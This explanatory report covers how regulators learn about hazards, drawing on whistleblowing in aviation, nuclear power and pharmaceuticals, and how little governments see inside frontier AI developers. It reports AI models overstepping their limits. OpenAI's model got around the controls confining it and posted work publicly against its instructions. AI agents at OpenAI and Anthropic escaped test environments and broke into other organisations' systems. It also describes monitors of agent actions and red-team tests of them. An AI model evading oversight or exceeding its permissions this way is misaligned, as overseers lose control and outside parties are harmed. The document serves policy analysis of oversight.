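# Why Regulators Struggle to See Inside AI Companies, and What Whistleblowers Revealed in Aviation, Nuclear Power and Pharmaceuticals

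## How regulators learn about hazards, and where whistleblowers fit

A regulator is a public body that enforces the rules for an industry and often writes them. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates aircraft, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) regulates nuclear power plants, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medicines. Each agency has to know what could go wrong at the companies it oversees, but the people who know most about that usually work for those companies. Governments now have the same difficulty with frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Sometimes an employee decides to tell the government what it is missing. Aviation, nuclear power and pharmaceuticals have decades of experience with such employees, while AI has a few years.

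### Why companies know more than their regulators

Economists use the term "information asymmetry" when one side of a deal knows something important that the other side doesn't. The usual example is a used car, where the seller knows that the gearbox slips but the buyer may not notice on a short test drive. The economist George Akerlof modelled this problem in his 1970 article "The Market for Lemons". According to the online reference Econlib, the model explains why cars only a few months old sell for well below their new price. Buyers cannot tell the bad cars from the good ones, so they pay less for all of them.

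A company usually knows more about its hazards than the agency regulating it, much as a seller knows more than a buyer. *Seeking Truth for Power* (Coglianese, Zeckhauser and Parson, 2004), a law review article on how agencies get information from industry, gives the example of vinyl chloride, a gas that chemical firms use to make plastic. The firms knew about the health risks of their emissions decades before the government did, or could have. Manufacturers have this advantage because they run their own tests, hear complaints from customers and workers, and own the production process. IBM, for instance, kept a database of the chemicals in its factories, its employees' exposure to them and those employees' medical histories. An outside researcher would struggle to assemble anything similar. Companies tend to have an even greater advantage in knowing what could be done about a hazard, how long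 a change would take and what it would cost.

Unlike a car buyer, who can pay a mechanic or walk away, a regulator has to deal with the company, and the company has good reasons to keep quiet. The more an agency learns about what a firm can do, the more easily it can justify a stricter rule, while the firm loses almost nothing by staying silent. Coglianese and colleagues add that this applies to whole industries. One firm's disclosure also hurts its competitors and cannot be taken back, so they all benefit when everyone stays silent. Information can still come out when a new rule would cost one firm less than its rivals, or when someone inside a firm does not share its interest in silence.

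### Five ways a regulator hears of a hazard

News of a hazard reaches a regulator through company reports, inspections, tests and audits, accidents, or insiders.

Regulators learn much of what they know about hazards from company reports. A drug company has to file the data from its clinical trials before it can sell a medicine, and an aircraft maker has to submit extensive test results before the FAA will certify a design. The agency usually has no independent way to check these reports, so it depends on the company's honesty. When Eli Lilly applied to market the drug Oraflex, it left out overseas deaths that doctors had associated with the drug. Oraflex reportedly caused about fifty deaths in the United States before it left the market.

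Reports also depend on the agency having the legal power to demand them and knowing what to ask for. A firm ordered to answer a question rarely volunteers information the agency did not think to request, and a partial answer is much harder to spot than a missing one. US law requires chemical companies to give the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) their studies of toxic substances, with fines of up to 25,000 dollars a day for each violation. The EPA once offered a five-year amnesty to companies that admitted withholding studies, and received 11,000 that it should already have had when it was setting its priorities. Some of the companies said that the rules had been unclear, which may well be true.

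Inspection lets regulators check a company without relying on its own account, but it depends on having enough inspectors and on the hazard being visible on the day they come. The AFL-CIO, a federation of US trade unions, counts the inspectors at the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety agency. Georgetown University's *Kalmanovitz Practitioner Fellow Debbie Berkowitz Quoted in AFL-CIO Report* gives the latest figures as 5 inspectors per million workers, enough to visit each workplace once every 191 years. Unions want more inspectors, so they have a reason to publicise such figures. The 191-year figure is also an average, and OSHA does not spread its visits evenly. Coglianese and colleagues describe an OSHA programme that exempts employers with strong safety records from routine inspections, though the agency still investigates accidents and workers'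 complaints at those sites. Inspection therefore depends partly on what workers choose to report.

An agency can also run its own tests or have an outside auditor examine the company. This takes expertise and access to what the company knows about its own product. In the 1990s David Kessler, then head of the FDA, assigned one of the agency's laboratories to prove that cigarette makers were adding nicotine to their products. The chemists tested tobacco, paper and filters hundreds of times, then spent weeks looking for mica particles that might have pointed to added nicotine. Neither effort produced usable evidence. Audits are a common proposal for AI. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) include audits, by the regulator or a third party, among the ways for governments to see into AI development. They also warn that an agency short of expertise is more exposed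 to regulatory capture, in which it comes to serve the industry it oversees.

Regulators can learn about hazards from accidents without anyone's cooperation, and a company will find it hard to hide a bad accident. But the harm comes first, and the regulator still has to find the cause. After a run of blowouts in Firestone tyres, the US road safety agency had to work out how much of the blame lay with heat, drivers who let their tyres go soft, the tyres' design or manufacture, and the vehicles. Manufacturers hold much of the evidence on such questions, so the agency still depends on them for information.

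When other sources fail, regulators can turn to insiders. After the laboratory work failed, Kessler told his staff to find current and former employees of the tobacco companies. One of them confirmed that the technology existed to make nicotine-free tobacco, which the industry had strong reasons to hide. According to Coglianese and colleagues, most of the informants agreed to talk after little more than a promise of confidentiality and an appeal to civic duty.

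An insider can also help with the worst problem with company reports, which is that the agency doesn't know what to ask for. In 2003 an insider in the mutual fund industry tipped off New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, about illegal trading practices. The tip helped the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal financial regulator, work out what information to order the funds to hand over, and new rules followed. The power to issue subpoenas would not, by itself, have shown the agency what to request. An insider can also answer follow-up questions, unlike a filed document.

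Insiders can be wrong, and some have grudges, so a careful agency looks for a second source before it uses an informant's account. The second source also makes the informant harder to identify. Regulators learn about a hazard this way only if someone inside knows about it, is willing to risk their career to report it, and finds an official who will listen. Most whistleblowing law deals with the risk to the person's career.

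### What the law protects

A whistleblower is a person with inside access who reports a danger or wrongdoing to someone able to act on it. A report is a protected disclosure if the law forbids the employer to punish the person for making it. Retaliation is that punishment, which can be dismissal, demotion, threats or something subtler.

The broadest whistleblower protection law is probably the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), which sets minimum standards for all member states and covers transport safety, nuclear safety and public health, among other fields. The United States protects whistleblowers industry by industry. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025), an advocacy paper, lists separate federal protections for workers in aviation, nuclear power, food safety and mining, and found none for workers at AI companies as of June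 2025.

Laws differ on what a person may report. Some American states protect reports of illegal acts, and Wilson and colleagues give California's general law as an example. New York's law also covers a serious and specific danger to public health or safety. This difference matters a great deal to an engineer who finds a danger that no rule forbids. The European directive goes slightly beyond illegal acts, to conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without strictly breaking it. It also protects whistleblowers who turn out to be wrong, provided they had reasonable grounds to believe at the time that the information was true. Those who knowingly report false information face penalties.

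The European Union also defines retaliation broadly, to include dismissal, lost promotions, bad references, ostracism, industry-wide blacklisting and psychiatric referral. Its rules protect contractors, shareholders, trainees, former staff and job applicants, many of whom an employer can hurt without dismissing anyone.

Retaliation is hard to prove because an employer can nearly always find another reason for a dismissal. The directive therefore shifts the burden of proof. Once a worker shows that he or she made a report and then suffered some detriment, the court must presume retaliation, and the employer has to prove that it acted on justified grounds. Employers could also use contracts to get around these protections, so the directive bars any agreement that waives workers' rights under it. In American nuclear power, the NRC similarly banned settlements of employment disputes that would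 stop a worker from talking to the agency.

### Inside the company, to the government, to the public

A whistleblower can go to the employer, to a government body or to the public, and the legal conditions generally get stricter in that order.

Lawmakers tend to prefer internal reports. During negotiations over the EU's whistleblower directive, the Council of the European Union (2019), which represents the member states' governments, argued that these reports get problems solved early and spare companies reputational damage they may not deserve. The directive requires companies with 50 or more workers to run a reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and respond on the substance within about three months. Internal reports can get a hazard fixed, but they don't reduce the information asymmetry between company and regulator unless the company passes them on.

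A report to a government body is the kind that closes the gap in what regulators know. The directive encourages workers to try the internal channel first where that would work and carries no risk of retaliation, but lets them go straight to the authorities. The authority has the same seven days to acknowledge the report and three months to give feedback, or six if it can justify the delay. Confidential business information is less of an obstacle than companies sometimes suggest. As Wilson and colleagues explain, US federal trade secrets law protects a whistleblower who takes such material to an official or a lawyer, or files it in court under seal. That protection does not cover giving the same document to a newspaper.

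Going public, usually through the press, is the last resort in most systems. The European Union protects whistleblowers who do so if they have already reported to the authorities and no appropriate action followed in the time allowed. It also protects those who have reasonable grounds to believe that the public is in imminent or manifest danger, or that an official report would bring retaliation or be ineffective, for instance because the authority is colluding with the company.

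### What an insider does to a company's sums

Whistleblowers can also affect companies that nobody ever reports, because the possibility of being reported changes their incentives. The following example uses invented numbers to show how.

Suppose a company can gain $20 million by skipping a required safety step, and the fine if the regulator catches it is $100 million. If inspection is the only means of detection and has a 10% chance of success, the expected fine (the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it) is $10 million. This is less than the gain, so the company profits on average by skipping the step.

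Suppose there is also a 15% chance that an insider reports the company, independent of whether inspectors notice anything. The company escapes detection only if both fail, and the chance of that is 0.9 × 0.85, or 76.5%. The chance of detection is therefore 23.5% and the expected fine is $23.5 million, so skipping no longer pays. The break-even point is a 20% chance of detection. Without insider reports, the government could make the company break even by doubling either the chance that inspectors catch it or the fine.

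| Situation | Chance of detection | Expected fine | Average result of skipping the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection alone | 10% | $10m | $10m gain |
| Inspection, plus a 15% chance of an insider's report | 23.5% | $23.5m | $3.5m loss |
| Fear of retaliation cuts the chance of a report to 10% | 19% | $19m | $1m gain |
| 15% chance of a report, but the agency acts on only half of reports | 16.75% | $16.75m | $3.25m gain |

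The table shows that the deterrent is fragile. Skipping the step becomes worthwhile again if staff are moderately afraid to report it, or if the agency shelves half the reports it receives.

The simplifications about how companies behave matter less than the assumption that insiders and inspectors find problems independently. Real companies do not always calculate so coldly, and fines are not their only worry. Coglianese and colleagues point out that a firm that depends on an agency's approvals may also face closer scrutiny and slower decisions on its next application. By contrast, insiders would add much less than the table shows if they reported only what inspectors were going to find anyway, and slightly more if they reported exactly what inspectors miss.

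The example also assumes that a rule exists for the company to break, that the agency believes the report, and that it acts. The FDA believed its tobacco informants and used what it learned to build a case that cigarettes were devices for delivering a drug. In 2000 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress had never given the agency authority over tobacco products, so the FDA's attempt to regulate them failed.

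## What AI developers know that governments do not

The FDA's chemists could buy cigarettes and take them apart, but governments often can't do the same with a frontier AI model, because the developer may use it internally for months before releasing it, or never release it. After a release, the model usually still runs on the company's computers, and customers send requests to it. They learn how the model handles those requests, but very little about how the company built it, what went wrong during development, or why managers decided it was safe to sell.

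### From training to release

A developer trains a model on a vast amount of text and other data, adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the model's answers improve. The company knows what data it used, where the data came from and how much computing power (or "compute") the training took, while outsiders mostly have to guess. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) graded 13 AI companies on what they disclose and found that training data and training compute were among the subjects they disclosed least about. AI21 Labs, one of the 13, published its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025.

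A model's training compute and training data both matter to a regulator. Compute is a rough guide to how capable a model is, and the EU's AI Act presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, *Catastrophic Liability*, 2025). The training data may include the questions the company later uses to test the model, in which case a high score could reflect memory more than ability. Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately disclosed this overlap.

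Developers test a model during and after training, for instance to see whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. They publish some of the results in a system card, a report released with the model that also gives the developer's safety judgements. The company decides which tests to include, and readers usually can't tell whether it ran a test once or ten times, or left out one that went badly.

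Even a careful reader may not learn much from what an AI company publishes. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models, reviewed part of a report that Anthropic published in February 2026 on the risks of its models. METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". It said it would probably have disagreed with the report's conclusion if it had seen only the published evidence. According to METR, its reviewers also had five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

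AI companies may use a model internally before releasing it to the public, or without ever releasing it. This is called internal deployment. The developer knows how many copies are running, what they are doing and which systems they can access, while outsiders may not know that the model exists. Kierans and colleagues warn that such models could operate with wide permissions and stay invisible to regulators.

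Seeing only released models can distort outsiders' view of how fast AI is advancing. Anthropic finished training three new models between July and October 2026 and had not released them by early November, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at the public models could argue that, apart from one jump, the rate of progress had not changed. But with the internal models included, METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

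In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gave a partial view of the company's internal use of AI. It reported that the share of Anthropic's AI research and development that its model Claude "leads" was 26% in August, up from less than 1% in February. The figure is based on a scale devised by the research group Epoch AI. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human involved. "Leads" means AL4, at which Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

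Anthropic produced the number from Slack messages and other internal work records, using its own models to rate how much of the work those models had done. The number could still be about right, but nobody outside the company can repeat the ratings without the records. It also isn't obvious whether an error would make the number too high or too low. A high figure might impress investors, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). But a high figure would also alarm anyone worried about AI building its own successors.

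Anthropic also disclosed that about 30,000 AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checked their actions before they took effect. In August it analysed more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000 that month. A second system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reached a human. Most of the blocked decisions may have been trivial, but the public can't tell how many were near misses.

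OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a near miss, a failure that could have done serious harm but did not. OpenAI had built a model to work on its own for very long periods and had given some staff monitored access. The model worked around controls meant to confine it, in ways that OpenAI's existing tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, and added a monitor that checks whole sequences of actions, since each step can look acceptable by itself. The company then restored limited access.

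By the time OpenAI published the post, staff had been using the model again for several weeks. Outsiders therefore learned of the failure, the pause, the repair and the restart on the same day, too late to influence any of them. OpenAI had shared good news about the model sooner, announcing about two months before the post that it had disproved a mathematical conjecture. In one of the failures, the model posted some work to a public website against its instructions, and other people saw it and used its method in their own work. Presumably none of them knew that the model had bypassed a security control to post it.

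OpenAI reasonably treats the episode as evidence for starting with limited, monitored use, since that is how its staff found the problem. It also disclosed the problem without waiting for a journalist to uncover it. But the post shows how little outsiders learn about the reasons for a launch decision, even when a company volunteers them. OpenAI tested its new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. It reported that they caught "considerably more" of the bad actions and that the ones they missed were of low severity. It did not publish how many situations it replayed, how many bad actions the safeguards missed, or any internal disagreement about whether this was enough.

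Sometimes the company doesn't know about the problem either. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a gap in its classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous content, had lasted eleven months. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes how the discovery led the company to revise an earlier risk rating. Insiders can't report a fault that none of them has noticed, but an outside inspector might have found this one.

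The developer also knows how well it protects the files that contain the model's weights. Anyone who copies those files can run the model without the company's safeguards. The company knows who has access and whether anyone has tried to steal the files, while outsiders usually get general assurances. Companies have let few outsiders examine their security, and some of those outsiders found weaknesses. METR reports that one of its staff spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and discovered several new vulnerabilities. In October, METR published a similar exercise at OpenAI, with a similar result. Both exercises mainly tested controls on the companies' own AI agents, so they are weaker evidence about theft by outsiders.

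### Why the information stays inside

Trade secrecy is the most ordinary reason AI developers know things that governments do not. The law protects a trade secret only while it stays secret, so a company that publishes a valuable training method permanently loses that protection. Outsiders have trouble getting such information even when they have a strong claim to it. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a law review article by Katyal, describes courts that refuse to let criminal defendants see the source code of software that produced the evidence against them. A researcher with a general interest in safety has a weaker claim than a defendant facing prison. Developers can also use contracts to prevent their staff from sharing what they know.

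Developers also worry about helping rivals, and they present this partly as a safety concern. In late 2026 Anthropic let METR study how far AI was speeding up its research, then redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show others how to go faster, and that the information was also commercially sensitive. Both reasons support the same redactions, so outsiders can't tell how much each one mattered.

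Secrecy can also protect against attackers. A detailed public account of how a company guards its weights, or of what its monitors miss, would help a thief. Sharing such information with more people gives attackers more targets, including testers. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and had later probed its infrastructure. It believes they reached nothing sensitive.

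The risk that rivals or hackers will exploit information is a decent reason for an AI company not to publish it, but a much weaker reason not to share it with a regulator in confidence. An agency can leak or be hacked, so the risk isn't zero, but governments already hold plenty of commercial and military secrets. A company that wants to withhold a test result from its own government needs some further argument.

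Even a well-informed agency could not run many of the important tests itself. Some need a version of the model without its safety filters, or earlier versions saved during training. Others depend on how staff use the model. METR's study drew on benchmark scores for unreleased models, interviews with researchers and informal polls on Slack. In those polls, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive. Only Anthropic could have collected this figure, though it deserves some scepticism because people are poor judges of their own productivity.

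Outside checks quickly go out of date because AI development moves so fast. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covered February to July. On 5 November, METR published its review of the report's section on automated research. By then, Anthropic had finished training at least one more model. Wan and colleagues took a year to produce their index. An inspector working at that pace would be describing models that the company had already replaced.

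Governments are also short of people who could interpret the evidence if they had it. METR had about 11 weeks with Anthropic's data, and both its researchers and Anthropic's remained quite unsure how to interpret much of what they saw. An agency would need staff with similar skills, but AI companies are competing for the same people with salaries that few governments can match. The work is also expensive. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Anderljung and colleagues' warning about regulators that lack expertise applies here, because an agency without skilled staff has to rely on the company to explain its own data.

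### What developers show to outside testers

Developers can reasonably reply that they already disclose a lot. Anthropic's August risk report is 186 pages long, and the company plans to regularly publish its measurements of AI-led research. Several developers also let outsiders examine their models, and that access has deepened.

At the lowest level of access, a tester uses a released model like any customer. Developers may also let testers try a model before its launch. METR published summaries of such tests for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September. Developers give deeper access when they share documents. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied both redacted and unredacted drafts of its argument that two of its models posed very little risk of sabotage.

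For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their best internal models, non-public information, and the models' raw reasoning, which is the working that a model writes out before it answers. METR reported that, apart from exceptions it noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. The later study at Anthropic added months of internal data and interviews with staff. Anthropic now plans to embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams.

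This is real scrutiny, and METR used it to publish conclusions that were awkward for the companies. METR takes no payment for its work, though the companies it tests give it access and free use of their models. But METR has needed an invitation to get that access, and the company can limit what it publishes afterwards. In the Anthropic study, METR kept the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material, but it could not publish the material itself.

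A body that has the power to request an outside review may not use it. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the company's directors, can request an external review of a risk report. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, noted that the Trust had not done so for the August report. METR later reviewed two sections of that report.

### Why silence does not give a company away

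One argument in economics suggests that regulators shouldn't need to worry so much about what companies know and they don't. In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that, under certain conditions, a seller's silence about quality reveals that the quality is bad.

Suppose every AI developer runs the same safety test, with scores from 0 to 100 and every score equally likely. A developer can publish its score or withhold it, but can't lie. If every developer withheld its score, customers and officials would assume the average, 50, so any developer above 50 would gain by publishing. Only scores below 50 would then be withheld, so customers and officials would assume 25, and every developer above 25 would publish. The process repeats until every developer except the worst has a reason to publish. Economists call this unravelling. If it worked, a government could assume that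 any withheld score was bad and would hardly need disclosure laws.

It fails if outsiders don't know whether the developer has any evidence. Change the example so that half of developers never ran the test, and nobody outside can tell which half. Silence could now mean a bad score or no score. Call the score that outsiders assume for a silent developer *t*. A tested developer publishes only if it scored above *t*. The silent group therefore contains the untested half, whose average quality is 50, and the tested developers below *t*, who average *t*/2. For the outsiders' assumption to be right on average:

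*t* = [0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × (*t*/100) × (*t*/2)] ÷ [0.5 + 0.5 × (*t*/100)]

The solution is about 41. A developer that scored 5 can keep quiet, and outsiders will treat it as a 41.

Real officials are worse off than the ones in this example, who at least know that the test exists. Before July 2026, a government had no particular reason to ask OpenAI whether it had paused a model for getting around its controls, and no one would have taken Anthropic's silence about its classifiers as a sign of an eleven-month gap.

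Unravelling also requires that outsiders can check what a company tells them. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which the company's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

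METR concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall, though the public wording was defensible, since 1.97 is less than 2. Readers could not have known about the understatement without the private version. When outsiders can't check claims, developers struggle to prove good results and can make bad ones look better, so publishing earns less trust than the theory assumes.

If publishing a result helps rivals or attackers, even a developer with excellent results has a reason to withhold them. Outsiders then can't infer much from silence, and a developer with something to hide can give the same explanation.

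### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a project led from Stanford University, is the best available measure of how much AI companies disclose. It scores companies on 100 indicators, each based on whether they publish a particular kind of information about the resources that went into a model, the model itself or its use after release. For the 2025 edition, Wan and colleagues contacted 23 companies and scored 13. They asked each company for a report on its practices, and gathered the information themselves for six, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI. They had some help from AI agents, whose findings they checked by hand. They also discussed the results with companies, which could clarify their practices.

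| Edition | Companies scored | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| 2025 | 13 | 40.69 | 95 |

IBM scored 95. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 36, so the companies closest to the frontier disclosed far less than IBM. xAI and Midjourney came last with 14 each. According to Stanford's AI research institute, HAI, those two shared no information about their training data, the risks of their models or what they did to reduce those risks. Companies that publish their models' weights were not necessarily open about other things. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all publish weights, and they averaged 30.

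The fall in scores since 2024 probably exaggerates the decline in transparency. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the team changed the indicators and made several of them stricter. The 2024 scores had also risen partly because companies disclosed information for the first time in their reports to the Index. In 2025, companies that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher, so the score partly measures willingness to write one. But some companies did stop disclosing information they had disclosed before, and scores fell sharply at OpenAI (14 points), Meta (29) and Mistral (37).

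The Index also gives points for disclosing facts about energy use and the workers who label data, which would not help an official judge whether a model is dangerous. It does not count what companies tell governments privately. It is still fairly strong evidence against unravelling. IBM disclosed six things that no other company did, and its competitors evidently felt little pressure to match it. IBM sells mainly to other businesses, which may demand more information than consumers do.

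Five companies in the Index belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. All five ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that large developers want to avoid a conspicuously bad score but gain little from a very good one. The researchers do not expect market forces to bring improvement on most of the subjects where companies are secretive, and they think governments should consider stepping in.

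## What the law lets governments demand from AI developers

By December 2026, the European Union and California could legally require frontier AI developers to report safety problems, and a New York law was due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The US federal government still relied mostly on voluntary cooperation. Under all of these laws, the developer is the first to judge whether an incident is serious enough to report.

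Kodama and Chen (2026), in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for staff at AI companies, give these deadlines:

| Law | Event | Time to report |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, through its Code of Practice | Serious disruption to critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| | Death of a person | 10 days |
| | Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |
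| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days |
| | Incident posing an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Safety incident | 72 hours |

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act gives officials more power than the American state laws do. Developers of general-purpose models have to keep technical documentation and publish a summary of their training data. If a model could cause large-scale harm, the developer also has to assess that risk, keep records of incidents and protect the model against theft. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has had the power to enforce these duties through its AI Office since 2 August 2026.

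The Code of Practice explains how developers can comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed it. Meta has not, so it must show compliance another way. After first reporting an incident, a signatory must send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the problem. The signatory must explain the cause and the chain of events, which gives officials an account to check.

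Signatories also agree to let qualified outsiders test their new models. The code recommends at least 20 working days' access before release, and testers may need to read the model's raw reasoning or try a version with few safeguards. A developer can skip the outside test for a model that counts as "similarly safe or safer", a comparison that depends heavily on the developer's own evidence.

If the Commission wants more than a company has volunteered, it can send a binding request for information. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the request must state its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. It can then require changes and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in Europe. A developer that ignores a request, gives misleading answers or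 obstructs an evaluation can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover.

The AI Office sent its first binding requests in late August. One set went to developers that the Commission did not name and covered security, outside testing and the monitoring of released models. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

On 6 November the Office sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had escaped from test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told journalists in Lisbon that the companies had filed incident reports, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. The Commission wanted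 to know how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. Virkkunen added that the companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing, a problem that a reporting duty can do little to solve.

It isn't clear how far the Act covers such incidents. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses for research or development before putting them on the market. In October Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) asked whether the Act covers a model that escapes from testing, and Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reported that lawyers contested the law's reach. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official answered that the Office would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act would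 apply once a model got out and affected the EU market.

This reading makes sense for a model that has already attacked someone. But it leaves much internal deployment uncovered, because a model could behave dangerously inside the company for months without affecting any market. It was also unclear how hard the Commission was pressing. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* noted that the legal form of the Commission's letters to OpenAI and Anthropic was not public, so outsiders could not tell whether the companies had to answer.

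The Office also seems unable to inspect a developer's premises when it investigates a model. Mondaq describes a power to interview people and inspect premises, but only for investigations of AI systems, such as a product that a developer builds on its own model. For models, Mondaq mentions information requests and evaluations. Businesses that build products on a developer's model can complain to the Office, and their complaints may help it decide what to ask.

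Staffing also limits the Office, which opened in 2024 with 140 staff, according to Gorjeanul's *Oficiul pentru Inteligența Artificială a fost inaugurat*. Its job includes promoting AI research as well as policing it. It can call on a panel of outside scientists, but one company, Anthropic, had to review more than 140,000 of its own evaluation runs to find three intrusions, Hardwareluxx reports. That is about a thousand runs for each member of the Office's opening staff.

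### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with at least 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's threshold. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, have heavier duties. They must publish a framework that describes how they assess catastrophic risks, work with outside parties and protect their model weights. Kodama and Chen point out that the framework becomes legally binding once published. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation for breaking its own framework or failing to report an incident.

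Companies therefore write many of the rules that bind them. A company that promises to run a particular test before every release can be fined for skipping it, while a competitor with a vaguer policy can't be fined for skipping the same test. SB 53 does at least make it risky for a company to publish a safety policy and then ignore it.

Developers must report critical safety incidents to the California Office of Emergency Services, but the definition is narrower than the name suggests. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can count even if nobody is hurt, unless it does so in a test designed to provoke deception. A company's engineers and lawyers could honestly disagree about whether a model deceived anyone or found a gap in its controls. If they decide that it found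 a gap, the state may never learn that they discussed it.

SB 53 also requires a large developer to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. It must do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it proposes. The federal government has nothing comparable. But California officials receive the company's summary of its own assessment, and Kodama and Chen mention no power for the Office to run tests or inspect the company. METR's doubts about the published version of Anthropic's February report show why independent checks matter.

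New York's RAISE Act is quite similar, according to Kodama and Chen, but requires a more detailed framework and faster reports. Faster reports help only with incidents a company knows about, so they don't help with undetected faults like the gap in Anthropic's classifiers.

Illinois's SB 315 adds outside audits. Auditors can examine the evidence behind a company's summary, while the officials who receive the summary usually can't. How much this helps depends on what auditors have to judge. If they only check whether a developer followed its own framework, a company with a useless framework could still pass.

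### Testing by invitation

The US Congress has not passed a law requiring developers to report dangerous incidents to the federal government. In a June 2026 executive order, the president asked them for early access to their models. The body best placed to test the models is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reported in June that Congress had never formally authorised it. A draft House bill would have done so and authorised $100 million a year for it from 2027 to 2029.

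Britain's AI Security Institute also tests models that companies agree to share. A voluntary arrangement can work better than a formal power that officials have yet to use. By May 2026 the institute had tested Anthropic's Mythos model, while the European Commission had held four or five meetings with the company without getting access, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. OpenAI, by contrast, had offered the Commission access to one of its models without being pressed.

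The US government has stopped AI models without an AI safety law. In June, Washington forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the standoff ended when the administration lifted export controls on two of them. Export controls let officials block a model but don't give them the test results they need to judge whether they should.

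In September six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. NDTV Profit's *‘Robust Internal Control’* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary and legally unenforceable. Anthropic's plan to embed outside evaluators dates from the same month, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match it, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

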